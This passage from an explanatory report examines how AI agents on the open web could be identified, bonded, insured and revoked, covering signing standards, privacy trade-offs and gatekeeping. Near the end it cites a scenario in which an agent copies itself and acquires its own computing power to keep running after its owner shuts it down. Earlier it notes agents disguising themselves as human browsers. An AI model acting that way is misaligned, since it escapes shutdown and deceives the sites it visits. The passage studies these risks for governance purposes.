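**Exclusion** has the same weakness. If a shop bans the comparison agent's key, the company can create another. Shops might instead share agents' reputations, but an owner can fake these too. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. In Reid and colleagues' example, one agent controls identities A, B, C and D, and uses the first three to report good dealings with D. The researchers suggest giving each person at most one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. This would expose the false endorsements, but the usual ways to check that people are distinct, such as official documents and telephone numbers, are hard to scale. Privacy also makes exclusion harder. In the Chinese system, a platform that doesn't know a person's name can't ban her, because she can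 register another agent and return.

A **bond** is a deposit that an owner loses if her agent breaks the rules. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes such deposits, held as a digital token, and a separate body to judge violations. It is an unreviewed working paper from the foundation behind the token, and it gives no evidence that deposits change how owners behave. Still, bonds work better than reputations when identities are easy to create, because each new identity needs a new deposit. Suppose an owner can gain €50 by copying a customer list and has a one in ten chance of being caught. Her expected loss is larger than her gain only if the bond exceeds €500. A bond of that size would shut out many hobbyists and would cover only a small part of the engineer's loss.

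**Insurance** could cover the rest. An insurer can charge careless owners more, but only if it can connect them to their earlier accidents. An owner who escapes a bad record by taking a new identity pays the same as a careful newcomer, so careful owners subsidise her. The owners most likely to cause harm are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily.

Dispute resolution requires both sides to take part and to have something to lose if they ignore the result. A marketplace can suspend a member who won't pay, but the suspension has little effect if the member can rejoin under another name. Agents that never joined the marketplace haven't agreed to its procedure.

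Servers could make registration worthwhile by refusing unregistered agents or limiting them to harmless things. A shop might show its prices to anyone but require a credential to place an order. This would protect the parts of the server where it controls access. But the technician mistakenly made the private customer list available to everyone, so requiring credentials elsewhere on the site would not have stopped an unregistered agent from taking it.

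### Standards and adoption

Work on signed requests has moved fairly quickly but hasn't yet produced a finished standard for agents. Meunier (2025) presented two early drafts and a live demonstration to the IETF's web protocol group in May 2025. The drafts build on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web messages. One of them, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), has since expired, and the current protocol draft has replaced it.

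*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' access to websites, cites a September version of the protocol draft with "ietf" in its file name instead of an author's surname. This normally means that a working group has adopted the draft, a step that comes before approval. According to *web-bot-auth*, an undated blog post, the group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, so it is late if that date is right.

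The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could identify software agents and control their access. The paper invites comment and imposes no requirements.

Few agents seem to identify themselves verifiably. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local internet addresses, which made them look like human visitors. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Some of those may disclose it anyway, and more companies may have started signing requests since the index came out in February. The index also covers prominent products, so it doesn't measure how many people run their own agents without identifying themselves.

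Payment companies have made more progress. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise a purchase made by an agent. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. A payment network can require identification because it can decline the payment. It has no such power over an agent that only reads a file or sends a database command, so it couldn't have helped the engineer.

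### Privacy and gatekeepers

If most sites demanded credentials, people who now browse anonymously would leave a trail wherever their agents went. An agent could reduce this trail by using a different identifier at each site, but sites would then find it harder to warn one another about a bad agent as well as to compile a profile. The Chinese system uses different reference numbers at each site but does not change its agents' addresses.

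Another approach lets the owner keep her credentials and choose what to show. The European Union's digital identity wallet works this way for people. According to He and colleagues, this approach would make accountability voluntary, because an owner could choose to show nothing. They also criticise the wallet's current technical formats, in which the issuer's signature on a credential looks the same each time the user presents it. An issuer that colluded with a website could recognise the signature and learn that the user had visited the site, even though European law forbids such tracking.

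The risk of state surveillance is harder to address. Security researchers have argued since the 1990s that systems giving governments special access to private data create a tempting target for thieves, add complexity, and make it normal for governments to demand such access. In reply, He and colleagues argue that using two separate agencies removes the single target and avoids some of the complexity. They admit that their architecture does not stop such demands from becoming normal. Registration is voluntary under present Chinese law, but a future law could make it compulsory, and it becomes less voluntary in practice as more services demand a credential.

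Large companies could also use identification to decide who may have an agent. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which already screens visitors for many websites, and Major works for Google. *web-bot-auth* lists an Amazon employee as a co-author of the companion draft, and Amazon blocks some rivals' shopping agents. None of this shows that they designed the proposal to exclude competitors, and any owner with a website can publish a key. But a site can still refuse an agent with a valid signature. If sites accept only a short list of well-known signers, an honest owner who runs her own agent may have a key that no site recognises.

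Pattison and colleagues want legislators to support common credentials alongside the duties on sites described earlier. Those duties might protect her, but a signature standard cannot enforce them.

### Who could revoke an identity everywhere?

Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for portable credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation currently issues them to agents on open networks. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have no incentive to do so for anyone else's. Companies may also adopt incompatible systems, and no institution has taken on the job of connecting them.

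Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer with Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that helped make encryption nearly universal by giving websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. But Let's Encrypt can work cheaply and without staff because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. An equally cheap issuer for agents would make identities easy to replace. One that verified people would be slower and more expensive, and would hold the personal information that owners want to protect.

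Even a trusted issuer couldn't reliably tell everyone that it had cancelled a credential, because it doesn't know every server that might rely on the credential. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem. If the comparison agent's credential lasts an hour, a server that misses the cancellation will accept the credential for at most an hour. But an agent that runs for three months would have to renew its credential more than 2,000 times, and it would stop working whenever it couldn't reach the issuer in time.

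Cancelling a credential also doesn't switch the agent off. Reid and colleagues consider that an agent might copy itself and obtain its own computing power, so that copies keep running after the owner thinks she has shut it down. No one has the authority to stop them across the whole network. Operators would have to act together to stop a failure spreading through several marketplaces and registries, and it is unclear whether the law would protect a company that interrupted everyone else's business to contain an emergency.

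An organisation acting alone can sign its own agents' requests, limit what strangers' agents can do on its servers, and share warnings about incidents. A government can also order issuers and server operators in its territory to act. But it can't make servers abroad check its list, and He and colleagues note that countries have no agreements to recognise one another's agent identities. They argue that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without equivalent legal safeguards. If countries followed that advice, the engineer's chance of finding the agent's owner would depend on where the owner had registered it.

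Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to bring the necessary parties together, but none has taken on the task. The issuer can cancel the comparison agent's credential, but each server's operator will still decide whether to check it.
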